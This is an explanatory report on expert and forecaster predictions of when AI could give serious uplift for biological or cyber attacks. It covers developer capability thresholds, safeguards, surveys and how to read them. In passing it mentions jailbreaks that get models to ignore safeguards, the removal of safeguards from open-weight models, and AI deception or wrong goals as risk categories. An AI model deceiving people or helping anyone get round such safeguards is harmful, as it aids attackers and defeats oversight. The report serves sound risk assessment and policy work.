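# When could AI enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks? The spread of expert timelines and what it means for regulation

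## What counts as serious AI help, and what the dates refer to

General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude can answer technical questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Abilities that help a student plan an experiment or a company find flaws in its own code could also help someone start an epidemic or disable computers on a large scale. Several AI companies test their models for such abilities. Biosecurity researchers, security specialists and forecasters have tried to estimate when the danger will become serious, and their answers range from already to not for decades.

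Experts' dates differ partly because they disagree about the world, and partly because they have different events in mind or mean different things by "serious help" and "catastrophe."

### Uplift

Researchers use the word "uplift" to mean how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 2 in 100 people succeed at a task without AI and 6 in 100 succeed with it, the relative gain is threefold and the absolute gain is 4 percentage points. A rise from 2 in a million to 6 in a million is also threefold, but it adds only four successes for every million people who try. An uplift figure therefore needs to come with the success rate without AI and the number of people it applies to.

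A scenario in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, illustrates the second point. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of people who could synthesise a virus from about 20% to 40% among laboratory biology PhDs, and from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The PhDs gain more percentage points, but there are roughly 150,000 of them compared with 20 million graduates, so the scenario adds about 30,000 capable PhDs and 2 million capable graduates. These figures are modelling assumptions, and nearly all of the people they cover have no wish to hurt anyone.

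How much a model helps also depends on what "without AI" means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its most demanding biology level, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, gave its comparison group an ordinary search engine. A new model might therefore help a great deal compared with the tools of 2021 but only a little compared with last year's free chatbots.

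Sources also differ on who counts as a novice. In this field the term means someone without laboratory training or, in cybersecurity, without advanced hacking skill. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in them. Anthropic's example of a "basic technical background" is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

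Good advice from a model does not guarantee uplift. Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Plans written with a model sometimes earned expert-level marks for their instructions, but the study confirmed a material improvement over the search-engine group only for radiological weapons. It also measured planning on paper, not the ability to carry out an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is one part of a longer chain, which in practice includes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (know-how gained through practice that is hard to write down).

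### Six events that a date may refer to

A forecast that "AI will enable an attack by 2030" could refer to any of six events:

- a model matches experts on a test;
- a trial shows that people perform better with a model than without one;
- a developer declares that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability;
- the ability appears in a model that anyone can download;
- someone attempts an attack with AI help;
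- an attack causes catastrophic harm.

Test results tend to come early, because a test needs only a model and a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, consists of troubleshooting problems like those virologists face in the lab. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top-performing virologists on it, according to *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

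A randomized controlled trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. The non-profit Active Site ran one with 153 novices and models from mid-2025, and found no significant benefit on its core laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* An observer who looks for expert-level test scores could therefore date the arrival of AI help to spring 2025, while one who requires a positive laboratory trial could consider models from the same year and decline to give a date.

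A developer's declaration is a decision about safeguards, which the company can make as a precaution before any trial has shown uplift. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" the models as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity. Two months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) declared for the first time that a model had reached OpenAI's top level in cybersecurity.

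A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor users and cut them off. It loses these controls once it releases the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Some forecasts count an ability as having arrived only after such a release. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study elite exploits, which are pieces of code that take over widely used software with high privileges and spread without any action by the user. Their milestone is a study in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to build such an exploit in three months of full-time effort. By default they assume open-weight release without safeguards. They did not consider the milestone met in July 2026, because nobody had publicly released a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with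 strong hacking skills, without its cyber safeguards. They said such a release might well meet it.

An attempt requires a person with a motive, and outsiders may never learn of it or may not be able to tell what the AI contributed. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group has found what it argues is the first exploit developed with AI for a previously unknown software flaw. Catastrophic harm is further off still, because the attacker also has to avoid arrest, the weapon or code has to work, and the damage has to spread.

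These events can also happen out of order. A state or criminal group could attempt an attack with a closed model years before an open-weight equivalent exists.

### From ability to catastrophe

Righetti's model quantifies the gap between being able to cause harm and causing it, for a scenario in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people in each skill group by the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past other obstacles and the police, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave strong laboratory and operational coaching and nobody added new safeguards. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

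An annual probability of attack can be converted into the date by which the chance of at least one attack reaches 50%. If the chance is p each year and stays fixed, the chance of at least one attack within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Suppose two experts agree that the ability arrives in 2027, but one puts the annual chance of an attack after that at 5% and the other at 1%. The first estimate gives even odds of an attack by around 2040, and the second by around 2096. The experts disagree about people, policing and epidemics rather than about AI, and both of their figures fall well inside Righetti's range. At the ends of that range, the wait for even odds would be about 5 years or about 460. The fixed rate is a simplification, since both AI and defences will change.

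A risk can be large even if its forecast date is late. Expected damage is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% annual chance of an event that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. An expert who thinks an attack will probably not happen this century can therefore favour strict precautions now without contradiction.

### The levels that developers watch for

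A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer or regulator, at which stronger safeguards are required. For biology, OpenAI and Anthropic each use two.

The lower threshold concerns AI help with known weapons for people with basic training. OpenAI calls it High, and a model reaches it if it gives such people meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. A model meets Anthropic's version if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds both obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Deploying a weapon is a separate obstacle from producing it, so a model could meet OpenAI's definition before Anthropic's.

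The upper threshold concerns experts and novel weapons. OpenAI calls it Critical, and a model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, by completing the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's test is whether a model could replace the world-leading specialist that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would otherwise have to recruit. It estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists, and puts the harm at the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Biological design tools, which are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological structures, matter more at this threshold than at the lower one.

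Crossing the lower threshold would increase the number of possible attackers, while crossing the upper one would increase the damage that a few skilled attackers could do. One expert may think the lower threshold is close and the upper one far off. Another may doubt that novices will ever manage the laboratory work and worry mainly about trained biologists.

OpenAI also uses the levels High and Critical for cybersecurity. A model is High if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The threshold is harder to set for ordinary cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* says it is unclear whether a 10% increase due to AI should be enough to trigger safeguards.

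Developers also revise their thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic added an upper level for weapons development, which then covered help for moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The meaning of a prediction about when a model will "reach the upper threshold" can therefore change even if the models stay the same.

### Who makes the forecasts, and how to read them

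*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the links between a model's abilities and real harm are too complex to convert a test score directly into a level of risk. Instead, it uses expert estimates, given as a best guess and an interval.

Domain experts know about the weapons or the defences against them. Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, 59% of whom reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. AI researchers and other technologists know more about how the models are likely to develop. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey, draws its experts from computer science, economics and technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three anonymous rounds. They included professors, policymakers, staff of AI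 safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments. They made up half of the 170 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier exercise on global catastrophes, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that they disagreed substantially with the domain experts. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it is still an open question whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack, and the domain experts who might judge it better are scarce.

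Surveys usually report the median, the date with half of the answers earlier and half later. If nine people give the years 2027, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2032. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, runs from 2028 to 2040. This range measures how much people disagree with each other, and each person's own uncertainty may be wider.

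A conditional forecast is the probability of an event assuming something else has happened, such as a model reaching a stated ability. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 2% if AI reaches that ability and 0.5% if it does not, and sees a 40% chance that AI reaches it. The overall forecast is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 1.1%. Quoting the 2% as a prediction omits the condition that AI reaches the ability. Dates can be conditional too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a wave of the monthly panel, experts gave even odds that a major AI-driven harm event would happen by 2035, assuming one ever happens.

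### How large a catastrophe

The surveys also differ in the size of the event they ask about.

| Size of event | What the question covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Any AI-driven event | Forecasting Research Institute |
| At least $10 billion in damage | One attack by a self-spreading program that destroys or locks data | Halstead and Righetti |
| More than 100,000 deaths | A human-caused epidemic | Forecasting Research Institute |
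| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Any of 24 kinds of AI risk | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | Global catastrophe, from AI or from any cause | Forecasting Research Institute |

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage, so an event at their level has already happened once without modern AI. By contrast, a report by van der Merwe in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series describes a catastrophic attack on the power grid as a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, which would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack so far.

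Definitions that can be met by either deaths or financial losses need particular care. Saeri and colleagues warn that their respondents may have concentrated on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. Their scale equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. The panel question that pairs the same sum with 50 deaths implies $2 billion a death. Righetti equates about $100 billion with 12,000 expected deaths, or roughly $8 million a death. A costly cyberattack that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe under either of the first two definitions, and a forecaster who expects such an attack soon may still think a mass-casualty biological attack very unlikely.

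## What surveys and forecasting panels predict

The main surveys have asked when AI will reach a particular ability, or how likely a given amount of harm is within a set period. They have not asked directly when the first catastrophic AI-enabled attack will happen. Their respondents include biologists, AI specialists, US national security staff and superforecasters. Nearly all the answers were given between December 2024 and July 2026. AI models improved quickly over that time, so respondents in different surveys often had different generations of models in mind.

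### When dangerous help arrives

The survey by Williams and colleagues was the largest on AI and biological weapons when it came out in July 2025. Its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most expected the AI abilities on the survey's list to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably also reached another ability on the list, giving strong answers to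 long questions about biological threats.

Forecasters expect much slower progress in hands-on laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before and after they learned the results of Active Site's trial with novices. In that trial, 5.2% of the people with AI completed all three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. After learning this, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete all three tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030 with that year's AI models. The middle half of the answers for 2030 ran from 8% to 15%.

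Many national security practitioners think that AI already adds to the danger or soon will. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people in the United States for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032.

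Only 25 people, mostly weapons specialists, answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 33% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, 37% expected it to do so within two to three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. The first two figures represent only eight or nine people each, and the word "meaningfully" doesn't specify how large the increase is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and they warn that their sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

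One forecaster, writing in the second half of 2025, judged that AI could already help experts obtain and use known biological weapons, and gave late 2025 as the median date for AI giving novices the same help. For novel weapons, the forecaster's median dates were late 2026 for helping experts and early 2028 for helping novices. The dates for known weapons rest mainly on companies' test results. Those for novel weapons have less biological evidence behind them, because the forecaster extrapolated from the length of software tasks that AI can complete and from predictions of human-level AI.

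### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

Williams and colleagues also asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Respondents then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had shown certain abilities in tests during the first quarter of 2026. If AI had matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts' median rose to 1.5% and the superforecasters' to 0.7%. If AI had helped with laboratory work, attack planning and obtaining genetic material all at once, the experts' median was 2.3% and the superforecasters' was 3%.

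If the annual risk stayed constant at 0.3%, the chance of at least one such epidemic within 25 years would be about 7%; at 1.5%, it would be about 31%. The experts gave estimates only for 2028.

The 1.5% figure may not be the experts' current estimate, even though a model has now passed the virology test. Parry and colleagues put a similar question about 2028 to their 77 forecasters several months after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median was still 0.3%. Some of the gap may exist because the two groups were made up of different people. It may also exist because people who imagine an AI passing a difficult test also imagine it being very useful in practice, and then find the real model less impressive.

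Although the median was stable, the forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those probabilities mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results also disagreed. Their median was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

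Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a new trial found strong uplift. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker faces obstacles besides the laboratory work.

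### Disasters involving AI of any kind

Other panels have considered much broader events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel, in the ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026), how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters both saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

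Without that assumption, multiplying the experts' answers gives a rough forecast of about 16% (0.62 × 0.25) by 2031 and 31% (0.62 × 0.5) by 2035. The true figures could be somewhat higher because the 62% leaves out events after 2050.

The panel most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less common answers. A train crash that killed 50 people because of a faulty AI system would meet the definition, so 2035 is not a forecast date for an AI-enabled epidemic.

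The same panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. The forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster could kill so many people, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

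Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher probabilities for the near future. They surveyed experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks" and 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities."

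Both categories cover much more than terrorism and hacking. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes any deliberate use of AI to develop or use weapons, so it covers a state's autonomous weapons as well as malware and biological weapons. The dangerous capabilities category covers abilities such as deception, political strategy and cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or a malfunction. An AI-assisted biological attack could belong in both categories, so the two percentages should not be added together.

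The severity scale from the research group MIT FutureTech covers ten types of harm, and the researchers told the experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. An event could therefore count as a catastrophe without causing a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, for example if infrastructure collapsed across a continent or democracy collapsed worldwide.

These percentages are means, which a few very high answers can raise considerably. If eight out of ten experts say 5% and the other two say 85%, the mean is 21% but the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows the uncertainty in the mean, not the range of individual opinions. They add that their respondents were specialists in AI risk with no established forecasting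 record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

The national security practitioners were also divided. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% chose a probability of at least 10%, while most chose lower figures, such as 1% to just under 5%.

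### Cyberattacks and cybercrime

The monthly panel's most detailed cyber forecasts are about financial losses. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert predicted $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

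These sums are large, but they imply slower growth than in the recent past. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, while the forecasts imply about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. Many respondents expected the increase to come from deception, such as faked video and messages tailored to each victim. The forecast is therefore more useful to a regulator for assessing fraud than for assessing attacks on power grids or hospitals.

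Practitioners with cyber expertise expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 42 people answered the section on cybersecurity. Of these, 92% said that current AI agents could discover software flaws on their own, and 90% rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws as a high or critical risk. While 88% expected AI to make defence significantly or transformationally more effective, 57% thought that the balance would tilt towards attackers. Their report gives no date for a catastrophic cyberattack.

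Some questions on public forecasting sites have already passed their deadlines. One example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), covered the period up to 1 July 2026. To count, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, come from a group with ties to a state, and disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 large economies. The threshold for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough. The 67 participants gave a final forecast of 4%, and the question resolved as "did not happen."

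That 4% is the last forecast before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack. It does not show how likely participants thought an attack was when the question opened in December 2025. An attack would not have counted if investigators could not link it to a state, or if nobody noticed that the attackers had used AI.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also gave low probabilities to attacks before 2025. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack, and 84 forecasters put the chance at about 1%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered any major attack in which a language model played an important part, and 132 forecasters put the chance at 0.4%. Both questions resolved as "no." These results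 are only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because "no" would also have been the most likely outcome if the chance had been 5%. They are also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far better at hacking than those of 2023 and 2024.

### How much safeguards would lower the risk

Williams and colleagues asked their respondents to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with and without two sets of safeguards. The median expert's estimate was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with both. The first set required AI companies to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Under the second, major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar genetic material to screen customers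 and orders.

In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk of 0.3%, and the measures remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two measures also brought the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise the virus. These judgements assume that the safeguards work as intended and that the strongest models stay closed. If an equally capable open-weight model were available, reducing the risk would depend more on DNA screening.

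The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues expected less from safeguards. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks, the experts' estimated probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell by a little over two-fifths, to 12%. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about as much, also to 12%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The risks were also harder to control than a single route to an epidemic. DNA screening can stop an amateur from ordering the parts of a virus, but it has no effect on a state building autonomous weapons.

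Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents for the highest probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave both a limit and an estimate of the risk by 2050, 45% put the risk above their limit and another 16% put it in the same range as their limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster on the monthly panel both gave even odds that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds.

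### The forecasts side by side

The table gives medians unless it says otherwise.

| Who | When asked | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, biology survey | December 2024 to February 2025 | AI reaches the listed biological abilities | Mostly 2030 to 2040 |
| Same survey, experts | Same | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches a top virology team |
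| Same survey, experts | Same | The same epidemic, if AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25%; 0.4% with safeguards |
| Parry and colleagues | Before and after the trial results | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | 0.3% before; 0.2% after |
| Individual forecaster | Second half of 2025 | AI helps novices with known biological weapons; helps experts with novel ones | Late 2025; late 2026 |
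| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by September 2030 | 21.0% (mean); 12% with mitigations |
| Same study | Same | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by September 2030 | 21.5% (mean); 12% with mitigations |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April to July 2026 | AI meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons | Already, 33% of respondents; within two to three years, 37%; unlikely ever, 12% |
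| Same survey | Same | AI-caused catastrophe with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, monthly panel | May to June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% |
| Same panel, experts | Same | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 1% with slow AI progress; 5% with rapid progress |
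| Same panel, experts | Same | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion with slow progress; $70 billion with rapid progress |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 to July 2026 | State-linked AI cyberattack disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% (final forecast); did not happen |
| dschwarz and will_aldred | May 2023 to December 2024 | AI cyberattack causes an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion before 2025 | About 1%; did not happen |
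| Metaculus | September 2023 to December 2024 | Major cyberattack that relies on a language model before 2025 | 0.4%; did not happen |

The longer-range forecasts are easier to compare as constant annual rates. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, and a 62% chance by 2050 is about 4% a year. The biology experts' baseline for a human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year. The monthly panel's forecasts for the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity are equivalent to 0.04% to 0.2% a year. Much of this hundredfold range comes from differences in the events being forecast. The highest rates are for questions that a financial loss or an accident could satisfy, and the lowest are for the one that requires hundreds of millions of deaths.

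Differences in definition do not fully explain the gap between forecasts. On a Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred, users have given a 40% chance to an AI malfunction causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. The monthly panel's criteria were much easier to meet, requiring only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from any AI-driven cause. Yet its experts gave only a 25% chance of such an event by 2031, even assuming that it will happen eventually.

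## The view that serious uplift has arrived or is close

Those who think AI already gives dangerous help with biological weapons, or will within a few years, include leaders and safety teams at major AI companies and some biosecurity researchers. Few of them predict an attack by a particular date. They argue that a shortage of skill has so far protected the world from biological terrorism and that AI is ending that shortage. They also think safeguards need to be in place before anyone can prove this is happening.

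### Amodei's forecast of 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out whether AI could supply the difficult steps in misusing biology. These steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. The models of July 2023 could fill in some of them, but "incompletely and unreliably." Amodei extrapolated from the pace of progress and saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to fill in all of them, unless suitable safeguards were in place.

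Those two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By the end of July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their newest models gave novices serious help. In an early 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might already give substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success." He believed models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

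By Anthropic's own assessment, AI came close to the level Amodei had forecast at about the time he had forecast. Outsiders have less evidence to judge by. Amodei gives no starting rate for the doubling or tripling, and Active Site's trial with models from the same period found no clear benefit for novices. Nobody had yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack when Transformer examined the subject in early 2026, but that is weak evidence against the forecast, because Amodei was describing what AI could do without safeguards and the companies had added some.

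### How the developers' judgements changed

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company could not yet place safely below it. Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but expected that a model in the near future might. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stronger safeguards, according to *Activating ASL-3 protections*. The company introduced them anyway, partly to test and improve them before they became necessary, and said that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

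The new safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. According to a statement by OpenAI's Boaz Barak in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, it was the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that one member of OpenAI's staff thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*,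 OpenAI said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5*, which followed a few weeks later, gives the same explanation.

These decisions put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards while the evidence was unclear. A developer that waits for proof of danger will leave its model with weaker safeguards during that time.

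The companies' later statements were firmer. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. Two months later, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities," although the company was still unsure how uplift in tests translated to the real world.

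In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, and concluded that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It placed Mythos 5 below the upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. That month it also judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the relevant ability. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having reached the lower threshold.

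Most recently, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, below the upper threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise, 32 participants used the model to work on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Twenty-seven participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

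Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have put it above. He also doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work and had apparently added no automated test for the upper threshold since May 2026. Slow tests are a growing problem when new models come out quickly, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November.

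Anthropic's May 2026 revision also made the upper threshold strictly harder to cross, as Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Under the earlier wording, a model could cross it by giving significant help with developing a novel weapon, even if the model could not replace a world-leading specialist. A model below the threshold in November might therefore have been above the one in force in April.

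### Motive without skill

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone who could start an epidemic today is probably a molecular biologist with a PhD and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the necessary skill and discipline. Amodei gives some exceptions, including Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of these attackers used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks even they could not have made or obtained one.

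If AI could guide an ordinary person through the work, many more people would have both motive and ability. Amodei compares this guidance to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, except that it would last for weeks or months. The user would describe what had gone wrong, and the model would suggest what to try next. The claim that AI could do this is stronger, and harder to test, than the claim that a chatbot can supply dangerous facts.

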